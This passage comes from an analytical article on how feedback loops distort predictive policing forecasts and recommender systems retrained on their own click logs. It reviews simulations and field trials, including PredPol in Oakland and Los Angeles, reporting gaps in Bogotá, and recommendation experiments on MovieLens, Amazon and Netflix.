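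PredPol uses only recent records, and Ensign and colleagues imitate this in their simulations by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. This keeps the urn small, so the split can change much faster. For Oakland, they used Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates, with 3.69 incidents in the area with the most records and 2.82 in the runner-up. At these rates the first area's share should be 56.7 percent, but over 1,000 simulated days it moved towards 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues found similar results without the disappearing balls, though by the calculation above these should take much longer to appear. Limited memory also adds the risk that an area loses its last ball, after which the officer never goes back to it.

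They also paired the first area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 past incidents and an estimated rate of 2.36 a day. The first area had 87 times as much recorded drug crime, but the estimated rates differ by a factor of less than 1.6.

### Adding reports from residents

Most police databases also include reported incidents, which arrive from both areas every day. Let w be the weight on discovered incidents and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, and assume for now that both kinds occur at the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B. If a share x of patrols goes to A, the average number of balls added each day is

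A: wxλ_A + (1 − w)λ_A

B: w(1 − x)λ_B + (1 − w)λ_B.

The split settles when A's share of the new balls is also x. For Oakland's two busiest areas with equal weights, w = 0.5, this condition becomes

0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.599, so about 60 percent of patrols go to the first area, compared with the 56.7 percent that would match the crime rates. This figure is calculated from the paper's formula and agrees with the simulations, in which the urn with equal weights settled near the right share but not exactly on it. The table gives the same calculation for other weights.

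| Weight on discovered incidents, w | Share of weighted records that come from patrols | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 0.11 | 6% | 57.1% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 68.3% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even a modest share of reports keeps the feedback from running away completely, because crimes in the area with fewer patrols are still recorded. How much distortion remains depends mainly on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80 percent of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6 percent from police on the scene. At 6 percent, the error in the table is less than half a percentage point.

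Drug possession has no victim to report it, so it is near the other end of the table. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also distinguishes between crimes that victims report and crimes that police discover, and warns especially of feedback from drug arrests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) extends the warning to offences that British police discover by stopping and searching people. The runaway loop is therefore a serious concern for forecasts of drug or weapons possession, but a much smaller one for burglary.

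### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by adding one step. An officer who discovers an incident draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball is the other area's color. This discards a larger share of the discovered incidents in the area that police patrol more heavily.

Suppose A gets 90 percent of the patrols and the officer has a 10 percent chance each day of discovering an incident in whichever area they patrol. In 1,000 days the officer discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps 10 percent of A's incidents and 90 percent of B's, which leaves about 9 from each. The new records correctly show equal crime rates, even though the patrols were unequal.

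This is the same as weighting each incident by the inverse of the chance that the officer was there to see it. If p_A and p_B are the areas' shares of patrols, the second draw keeps an incident in A with probability p_B = p_A·p_B/p_A and an incident in B with probability p_A = p_A·p_B/p_B. Both share the factor p_A·p_B, so only the weights 1/p_A and 1/p_B affect the comparison. Survey statisticians use these weights in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. In the example, weighting turns 90 incidents into 90/0.9 = 100 and 10 incidents into 10/0.1 = 100. It also uses all the records, whereas the second draw discards 82 of every 100.

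When the data also include reported incidents, the police should keep all of them, because the reports do not depend on the patrols. The filter applies only to discovered incidents, so a police database has to record whether each incident was reported or discovered.

The filter changes only a forecasting program's input data, so Ensign and colleagues could test it on PredPol without altering the program. They simulated one year of policing in Oakland 300 times. Each day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulated officer went to one of two areas with a probability proportional to its forecast. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share. They remained prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents. With the filter, the forecasts varied around the right share but were still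 noisy.

This is good evidence that the repair works when the officer chooses areas at random, but a department that patrols only the top 20 boxes does not choose this way. A box with no chance of a patrol produces no discovered incidents for the repair to weight. To make the repair work, the department would have to send some patrols to low-ranked boxes and spend less time where it expects the most crime.

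### More areas, and patrols that deter crime

A real city has far more than two areas. The Southwest division of the Los Angeles police alone covers 34 square kilometers, enough for about 1,500 of PredPol's boxes. Ensign and colleagues expect both the problem and the repair to carry over to many areas, but they warn of technical difficulties when the patrol probabilities are very small. If a box has a one in 1,000 chance of a patrol, the repair has to count each incident discovered there 1,000 times, so one chance discovery could move the box to the top of the list.

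The urn model also leaves out deterrence, the main reason for sending patrols to hot spots. If patrols prevent crimes, residents report fewer incidents where officers go, which makes the forecast partly self-negating. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, point out that a department could then withdraw patrols from places where they were reducing crime.

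A small change to the urn suggests that deterrence has a mild effect on where patrols go when the officer chooses areas in proportion to past reports. Suppose the urn uses only reported incidents, and a patrol prevents a fifth of the crimes that residents would have reported in that area that day. The long-run share of patrols in Oakland's first area then falls from 56.7 percent to 56.0 percent. If a patrol prevented all of those crimes, the share would fall to 53.4 percent. Deterrence could matter more under a strict ranking, where a small drop in reports can take a box off the list. Field trials have found mixed evidence on how much crime such patrols deter.

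The urn model also holds crime rates fixed. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study an inspector who faces both changing risks and offenders who respond to inspections. Opportunities to offend exist only in a high-risk state, and the inspector cannot directly observe when that state begins or ends. Catching an offender reveals that the state is high-risk, but the inspector can catch one only by inspecting.

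In a general model of inspections, such as tax audits, an inspector who looks only when the current data justify an inspection does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. The inspector stops looking as soon as a place seems safe, and so does not notice when it becomes dangerous again. The best policy continues some inspections in places that seem safe, to gather information. These inspections also deter offenders, but only if the offenders cannot see the inspector's data. If they can, all three policies do equally badly. The model does not estimate anything about street crime, but it gives a police department a reason to patrol low-ranked boxes even if the department has no interest in repairing its data.

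### When reports do not track crime

The urn model's most important assumption is that residents report crime at its true rate. If they do, a department can avoid the feedback by training only on reports, which is roughly what PredPol recommends. Akpinar and colleagues test this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already put a model of PredPol's type into use there, as they describe in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018).

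Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, between 5 and 18 percent of residents in each of the city's 19 districts had been victims, and between 13 and 33 percent of those victims had gone to the police. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes that matched each district's victimization rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained one model similar to PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. For each of 189 days, they selected the grid cells, each one kilometer square, with each model's 50 highest forecasts. They ran the simulation 50 times.

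The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in each district, so any large errors by the model trained on reported crimes come from the missing reports. In Usaquén, which had both the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, the model trained on reported crimes picked 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it picked 126.1 percent of the true number. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported, had to have 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A simple moving average of past crime counts gave similar errors, so the aftershock formula did not cause them.

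Dividing each district's forecasts by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right level, but often put them in the wrong cells. If a cell in Usaquén has ten crimes, residents will report 1.3 of them on average, but by chance they might report none or three. Dividing by the reporting rate of 0.13 turns these counts into estimates of 0 and 23. A better correction would need a reporting rate for each cell, which would mean surveying several hundred small areas separately. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers an easier check that flags areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but it can't be used to estimate how many crimes are missing.

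The Bogotá simulation has no feedback because its patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. The errors appear in the first forecast and do not grow. They still matter for the feedback problem because the repair, a filter on discovered incidents, relies on accurate reports and cannot correct for crimes that nobody reports. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once reports stop tracking crime.

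The model picked too many hot spots in some of Bogotá's working-class districts and too few in others, and Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts. Unequal reporting therefore did not simply favor rich districts over poor ones. Akpinar and colleagues caution that the pattern could differ in other cities.

Policing can also change how often people report crime. Isaac describes research on 26 large American cities that found a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the rate at which households reported thefts. In Milwaukee, by contrast, minority neighborhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after news that police officers had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. Crime reports can therefore depend partly on the deployed model. A forecast that sends more officers to a neighborhood could raise or lower the number of crimes its residents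 report, depending on how the officers behave there.

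## Crime forecasting in Los Angeles and Baltimore: what trials and simulations found

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's forecasts with real officers in Los Angeles, whereas the Oakland and Bogotá studies simulated patrols. Their randomized trial ran in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map. A random draw decided which map the division's officers got that day, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes when they had spare time. The researchers counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles across each whole division, over 510 days in all.

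The researchers also scored each map on days when officers were using the other one, to compare accuracy without the influence of the patrols. In Southwest, the algorithm's unused boxes contained 4.7 percent of the division's target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent. The algorithm also did better in Kent, England, where officers used neither map. These results make it fairly clear that the algorithm predicted recorded crime better than the analysts did.

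### Did the algorithm prevent more crime?

The trial's best-known result is that crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm and 3.5 percent with the analysts. These figures are estimates from a statistical model. Mohler and colleagues fitted separate lines for algorithm days and analyst days, relating the number of crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.43. On analyst days, the figure was 0.47, with a standard error of 0.51. At average patrol levels, about 620 minutes a day, the line for algorithm days implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week, which is 7.4 percent of the 58 expected without patrols.

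Only the algorithm's effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that it beat the analysts. The two slopes differ by 0.51, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.67). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the trial was not precise enough to establish a larger drop with the algorithm.

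The slopes also have another explanation. Officers have less spare time for the boxes on days with a lot of crime, which would produce a negative slope even if the patrols prevented nothing. The trial randomized the maps but not the patrol time, so it is safer to compare all the algorithm days with all the analyst days. Those counts are almost equal. Foothill had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days each, and North Hollywood had 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days. If the true effects were 7.4 and 3.5 percent, it should have been about 4 percent lower, but chance could easily explain the gap of 3 percentage points. The counts are therefore compatible with a real advantage for the algorithm or with none.

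Other field trials do little to settle the question. A review presented in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) found only six randomized field tests among 161 studies. One, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in the forecast areas reduced property crime by 31 percent, but this amounted to three fewer crimes in three months across three patrolled areas.

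Most of the people who ran the Los Angeles trial had a stake in PredPol. According to the paper's acknowledgements, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company, and three more of the seven authors sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces that took part. Mohler and Brantingham also wrote the 2018 study of arrests, with a third author. These ties are a good reason to want an independent replication, although the original paper includes the counts that weaken its conclusion.

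### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

Brantingham and colleagues used the trial to look for racial bias in arrests. They found no significant difference in the ethnicity of people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70, meaning that if the maps had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 70 percent of the time). In Southwest, Black people made up 67.3 percent of the arrests studied on algorithm days and 66.4 percent on analyst days. The total number of arrests hardly changed either.

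Inside the boxes, officers made nearly twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues explain this by the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, since the number of arrests per crime was no higher. (The table scales up North Hollywood's algorithm days to match its larger number of analyst days.)

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
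|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The division-wide result is based on thousands of arrests, but only about 6 percent of those on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a change in whom officers arrested there would barely affect it. The test on the boxes alone also found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but it included so few arrests that it could have missed a moderate one. In Southwest's boxes, officers arrested 158 Black people and 6 white people on algorithm days, and 71 Black people and 6 white people on analyst days.

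The study measures only the effect of switching maps. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not reveal whether officers arrested Black people too often under both maps. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

### Why the trial could miss a feedback loop

The arrest results are fairly reassuring about the algorithm's immediate effect, but they do not test the feedback in the Oakland simulation. In Los Angeles, PredPol learned from burglaries and thefts, which victims usually report, so a drug arrest in a box did not raise that box's forecast. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of data and are more pessimistic about forecasts based on arrests, or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

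The design could also hide a feedback loop that builds up over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division and added to the same records. If patrols on an algorithm day produced additional records in a neighborhood, both the algorithm and the analyst could use them the next morning, and their maps could shift in the same direction. Mohler and colleagues recognize that patrols on one day may affect crime on the next, but point out that random assignment exposes both kinds of day equally to this effect. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means the comparison cannot detect an effect shared by both.

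The trial was also short compared with the 365-day window of data the algorithm learned from. In Foothill it lasted 172 days, and officers used the algorithm's map on roughly half of them. Even by the end, officers had followed its forecasts on only about a quarter of the days in that window.

Officers can also remember earlier forecasts. In Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, compared with 27 percent of the analyst's, so officers could learn where the algorithm's boxes were and keep visiting them on analyst days. In the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), law professor Elizabeth Joh describes a general, unintended effect of the software, in which an officer who has seen many forecasts for an area may start to focus on it even when there is no current forecast.

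The Southwest results are weak evidence about the direction of the feedback. The algorithm's boxes there contained 4.7 percent of target crimes when officers were not using them and 3.9 percent when they were. If patrols had discovered many additional burglaries and thefts, this share should have risen, whereas deterrence would lower it. The difference is only eight crimes, which could easily be chance.

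A trial designed to detect a slow feedback loop would assign whole districts to one method for several years, keep their records separate and check the forecasts against surveys of victims. Mohler and colleagues suggest an easier improvement, adding patrol times and locations to the forecasting model. The model could then take into account that a box with many records had also had many patrols.

### Baltimore: PredPol against ordinary hot-spot maps

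Police sent patrols to hot spots long before PredPol existed, so it is more useful to compare PredPol with that practice. As the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop, "The comparison point is not no policing." *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates PredPol and two ordinary hot-spot maps on Baltimore's crime records. The maps use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at the location of each past crime and adds up the bumps. One map uses a month of records, which is closer to normal police practice, and the other uses a longer history to match PredPol's data.

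Each simulated day, the program distributes officers according to the latest forecast. Each officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting any given crime in the same neighborhood, so k officers detect it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The detected crimes, along with any that residents report, go into the records for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues tested eight settings, which combine 40 or 400 officers, all types of crime or only aggravated assaults, and either no resident reports or reports of 40 percent of crimes. They ran each setting 20 times, for 300 simulated days each time.

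Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It was also usually the fairest on two measures comparing neighborhoods where Black residents were the largest group with neighborhoods where white residents were. PredPol had the smallest gap in average share of patrols in five settings, and the smallest gap in patrols relative to crime in six.

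The trends were worse for PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each measure worsened during the simulation.

| Measure that got worse | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of patrols between individual neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

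PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in the share of patrols usually changed faster with the one-month map. By the last day, the long-term map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. PredPol's good averages are therefore partly due to its strong start, and a longer simulation might have changed the ranking.

Patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when PredPol was trained on aggravated assaults, but toward white neighborhoods in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly white, were among the neighborhoods whose share of patrols most often far exceeded their share of crime. Black neighborhoods still had more patrols on average in most of the simulations, but the feedback did not always shift patrols toward them as it did in Oakland.

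The racial gap also shrank in some settings, but this improvement may be temporary. Semsar and colleagues found that in each of these settings, patrols were moving away from the group that had more of them at the start. If Black neighborhoods start with more patrols and feedback gradually moves patrols to white neighborhoods, the gap narrows to zero and then opens in the other direction. Changes in crime itself can have a similar effect. If residents of a previously quiet area begin reporting more crime, officers move there from the old hot spots, and the gap may shrink until patrols become concentrated again in the new area.

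The simulation probably exaggerates the feedback for most crimes. When reports are included, 70 percent of crimes enter the records in a neighborhood with one officer, compared with 40 percent where there is none. In reality, police at the scene make only about 6 percent of crime reports. The simulated patrols also never deter crime, and simulated residents report crimes at the same rate everywhere, although real reporting rates differed widely between districts in Bogotá. None of the eight settings has complete records throughout, and without that baseline it is hard to separate the feedback from ordinary changes in crime over the year.

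### Does the model or the data drive the loop?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that PredPol's model can create a biased feedback loop even when the original data are unbiased. They blame its assumption that one crime makes others nearby more likely. To test this, they scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that every cell had the same true crime rate. The simulated police recorded a larger share of the crimes in cells with higher forecasts. A cell that happened to have a few more crimes early on therefore attracted more police, who recorded more of its later crimes. The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the cells had separated into heavily policed and lightly policed groups.

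Two of their other tests weaken the case against the model. When patrols produced no records, PredPol correctly treated the random crimes as background, and hot spots did not form. When patrols added only a few records, the cells did not separate into two groups either. Semsar and colleagues object that the model cannot be the whole cause, because the test without patrol records changed only the data. Chapman and colleagues also tried data resembling real crime in Kent, but there were too few crimes for a clear result.

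A better test would keep the patrol records and change the model, as the Baltimore simulation does. Neither the one-month map nor the urn model assumes aftershocks, yet the map's patrols became more unequal in six of the eight settings, and the urn model's feedback can run away completely. A feedback loop needs only patrols that follow the records and add to them. The model affects how fast patrols become concentrated, and the data affect where. Akpinar and colleagues attributed the errors in Bogotá to the data, but their simulation had no feedback, so their result does not conflict with this account.

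Replacing PredPol with a simple map of recent crimes will therefore not necessarily remove the feedback loop. The filter that Ensign and colleagues propose for discovered incidents would help with either method.

### Where police use crime forecasts in late 2026

Several of the best-known American programs have ended. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reported in July 2026 that Los Angeles had dropped PredPol in 2020, and that the police department's inspector general had found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, also banned predictive policing in 2020. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, another police-technology company, has since taken over its clients.

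R Street also cites a 2023 analysis which found that almost none of about 23,600 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. In the Los Angeles trial, only 81 target crimes occurred in the roughly 8,700 boxes the algorithm gave officers. Boxes this small will have no crime on nearly every shift, even if the algorithm has chosen them well, so the Plainfield result is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it may seem.

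Some police forces have also forecast which people will be involved in crime. Chicago's list, which the city abandoned in 2019, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The research organization RAND found that the first version did not reduce gun violence, though people on the list were more likely to be arrested. If arrests raise a person's score, such a list can help confirm its own forecasts. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited people whom an algorithm had flagged, including minors. The sheriff's office agreed in 2024 to end the program permanently as part of a civil-rights settlement.

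Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behavior by profiling individuals. PredPol forecasts where crime will occur without profiling anyone, so a ban of this kind does not address the feedback from patrols to its forecasts.

Forecasting continues elsewhere, often as part of larger software packages. According to Liberty's civil-liberties campaign *Demand Limits on Police AI*, British police use algorithms to predict offenders, victims and the locations of crimes. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes how the US Border Patrol uses AI to search license-plate records for suspicious driving patterns and flag vehicles for officers to stop. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity and pass the results to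 local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarizes the report.

If a system like this learns from the results of its own stops, it has the same limitation as a crime map. The records contain no search results for cars that officers didn't stop, so they can't be used to estimate how many offenders the system misses. Stopping some unflagged drivers at random would provide that data, but it is harder to justify than patrolling a few low-ranked boxes, because the US Constitution generally requires reasonable suspicion before an officer stops a car.

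## Recommender systems retrained on clicks they caused

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will choose and displays the ones with the highest predictions. It learns from a log of past choices, which can include only items that the system displayed or that people found by searching. A video that the system never displays gets no clicks unless people search for it, however much they would have liked it.

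If a recommender system shows one video nine times as often as an equally appealing one, that video will get about nine times as many clicks, and a model that ranks videos by clicks will then show it even more. Dividing clicks by displays corrects for this only if the two videos' audiences are alike. Platforms choose who sees each video, so its click rate among the people most likely to enjoy it is weak evidence of how often everyone else would click on it.

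A recommender's click log reflects both what users like and what the system showed them. Researchers have blamed retraining on such logs for making people's choices more alike, concentrating demand on bestsellers and pushing people's interests to extremes. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because few outside researchers can experiment on a live platform.

### Do retrained recommenders make people more alike?

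*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 people with fixed tastes over 1,000 time steps, with ten new items arriving at each step. People chose items partly by how appealing the items looked and partly by their position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

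The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders. One showed the most popular items, one matched items to people by their attributes, and one used friends' choices. The fourth used matrix factorization, which describes each person and each item by a short list of numbers learned from past choices and predicts how well they match. The researchers compared these with a recommender that picked at random and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true tastes.

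In one version of the simulation, each system trained once, halfway through. In another, it started earlier and retrained 90 times. Chaney and colleagues paired each person with the user the system considered most similar and measured their overlap as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above that level under every system except the random one, and kept rising. Randomly paired people also became more alike, most of all when the system recommended popular items.

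People whose choices overlapped more with their neighbor's also tended to get less value from what they chose. Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining makes people more alike without making them better off. The correlation is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests, since a person with unusual tastes might be badly served for other reasons. Comparing a system trained once with one trained repeatedly is also imperfect, because the first can recommend only items that existed when it was trained. Nobody chooses the same item twice, so its influence may fade simply because people have already chosen many of the items it can recommend.

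A more serious problem with using ideal recommendations as the baseline is that a recommender can fall short of them either because it learns from clicks it caused or because its model of taste is too simple. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) separates these causes by comparing a retrained recommender with a copy that learns from ratings of randomly chosen items. Both use the same kind of model, so any difference between them comes from the feedback.

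They ran this comparison with matrix factorization in two simulated worlds. In one, built from 100,000 real film ratings, feedback made different people's recommendations more alike. In the other, a version of Chaney and colleagues' own world, feedback made them less alike than they were when the model learned from random items. Chaney and colleagues' recommenders may still have made people too alike, but this result casts considerable doubt on the feedback loop as the reason.

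### Correcting the log for what people saw

Krauth and colleagues also propose a way to remove the effect of feedback from the log. Their method builds on the inverse weighting that corrects crime records for unequal patrols, and gives more weight to ratings that the system was unlikely to collect. A platform can do this more easily than a police department because its software sets the probability of each recommendation and can record it.

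The argument for the weights is causal. The platform wants to know how people would rate a film if it displayed the film regardless of their past behavior. In the log, past ratings influence which films people see, but only through the preferences the model has inferred from those ratings. The platform knows these inferred preferences, so it can adjust for them without knowing everything else about its users.

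Simple inverse weighting fails when a platform never recommends the same film to the same person twice. Once someone has seen a film, the probability of recommending it to them drops to zero and the weight becomes infinite. Krauth and colleagues instead use the person's rating from when the film could still be recommended. This assumes that a person would give a film the same rating at any time, that recommending one film does not affect ratings of other films at the same step, and that every film has some chance of being recommended to every person at some point.

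In the simplest case, there are N possible pairs of a person and a film, and the platform recommends one new pair at each step. After t steps, the weight on the rating from step s, which the platform had recommended with probability P, is

W = N/(N − s) × [t − s + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P].

When N = 10, the weight of the first rating (s = 1) after five steps is 5.6 if P was 0.5, 10 if P was 0.1 (as in a uniformly random choice), and 15.6 if P was 0.05. The largest of these weights is less than 3 times the smallest, compared with 10 times under simple inverse weighting. By the tenth step the log contains every pair, so there is nothing left to correct and the weight is 10 whatever P was.

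The correction made predictions more accurate in both simulated worlds, although learning from random items usually worked better. In another test, with 3,000 simulated people and 1,000 items, the average squared error was 2.00 with no correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with the new one. The correction made recommendations less alike in the world where feedback had made them more alike. In the other world, both the correction and learning from random items made them more alike.

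This is good evidence that the weights work as the theory predicts, but a live platform would have to meet the theory's conditions for them to work there. A homepage that always shows the 20 items with the highest predictions would have to include some lower-ranked items at random, just as police would have to patrol some low-ranked boxes.

### Bestsellers and individual variety

Feedback could concentrate demand on popular items even if it does not always make people more alike. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose the films in a log have 100 ratings each on average, and the recommended films have 150. If the platform adds one recommended film to the log for every nine older entries, the average rises to 105. If a recommender retrained on this log again favors films more popular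 than the average in its data, it starts from a higher average.

The researchers tested this on a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated which recommended films people would pick, and added those picks to the log with estimated ratings. They tried matrix factorization, a method based on similar users, and a plain list of the most popular films. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. The share of the catalog that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell, most sharply with matrix factorization.

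Women made up 28 percent of the users and gave a quarter of the ratings. The genre mix in their simulated profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's profiles did, and toward the average of the original population, which men dominated. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the recorded tastes changed. In the simulation, a woman who liked romances would still like them, but the system would have less evidence of it. Every addition to her profile came from a recommended list, so she could not correct the record by searching for something else.

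Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping with a recommender retrained every month. They used data on about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories. At each purchase, a simulated shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of purchases that came from recommendations, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 100 percent.

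They measured variety by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one item. At the end of the two years, full adoption had lowered the average shopper's Gini coefficient by 11 to 35 percent compared with no adoption, depending on the recommender, which means the average shopper's purchases had become more varied. But variety across the whole market fell under most recommenders, by up to 28 percent.

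These two results can both be true if everyone adds the same bestsellers to their shopping. For example, ten shoppers might each buy a different product ten times. If they all replace half of those purchases with the same brand of coffee, each shopper buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all sales. LightGCN, the recommender that reduced the market's variety most, recommended only the 20 most popular items when shoppers always followed its advice. It also made shoppers 110 percent more similar to one another. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the test, made them 33 percent less similar and left the market about as varied as it was without recommendations. The choice of algorithm therefore matters at least as much as the presence of a feedback loop.

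The individual result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Gini coefficient covers only the items a shopper has bought. A shopper who switches from nine purchases of vitamins and one of coffee to five of each lowers their coefficient from 0.4 to 0 without buying anything new.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) revised their interpretation in a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tracked variety month by month at a fixed adoption rate. Individual variety fell throughout the two years under all eight recommenders, and they call the earlier gain in variety illusory.

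This conclusion is too strong, because variety fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The recommender cannot have caused the decline at zero. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 percent of a shopper's options from their own most frequent purchases and another 40 percent from current bestsellers. Comparing users in the same month with and without recommendations is a better way to find the effect of recommendations. On that comparison, Last.fm listeners still had more varied listening when they followed recommendations, and Amazon shoppers changed only slightly. The follow-up gives good reason to doubt that the extra variety reflects exploration, since under one recommender Last.fm listeners mostly redistributed their attention among artists they already knew.

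### Evidence from live platforms

Field experiments have found opposite effects of recommendations on variety. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, where recommendations made each customer's purchases more varied but total sales less varied, as in the Amazon simulation. David Holtz and colleagues found in 2020 that personalized recommendations on Spotify made each user's listening less varied but spread total listening across more of the catalog.

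The largest recent experiment took place at Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80 percent of viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 8.56 million subscribers into two groups for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix's engineers released. These included new model designs, new features and different weights for plays and ratings.

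The updated recommender moved recommendations away from the most popular 5 percent of titles and toward moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalog hardly gained. Concentration on a few titles, measured as the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. Subscribers also watched 0.37 percent more hours and 1.2 percent more distinct titles. The average quality of the titles they played, judged by whether they kept watching and whether they gave a thumbs-up, stayed about the same.

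Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how much data each title has. When a recommender cannot predict well what someone wants, it defaults to popular titles. A better algorithm needs fewer plays to identify a good match. This helps titles with a moderate audience most, because the biggest hits already reach the people who want them and the most obscure titles still have too little data.

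This is strong evidence that improving a recommender need not concentrate viewing, but it provides little evidence about retraining. Both groups used recommenders trained on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, so the comparison would not reveal any harm common to both, much as the Los Angeles police trial could miss a slow feedback loop. A direct test would give one group a model trained only on randomly displayed titles, as Krauth and colleagues did in simulation. Collecting that data would take millions of random recommendations, which would annoy many subscribers. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

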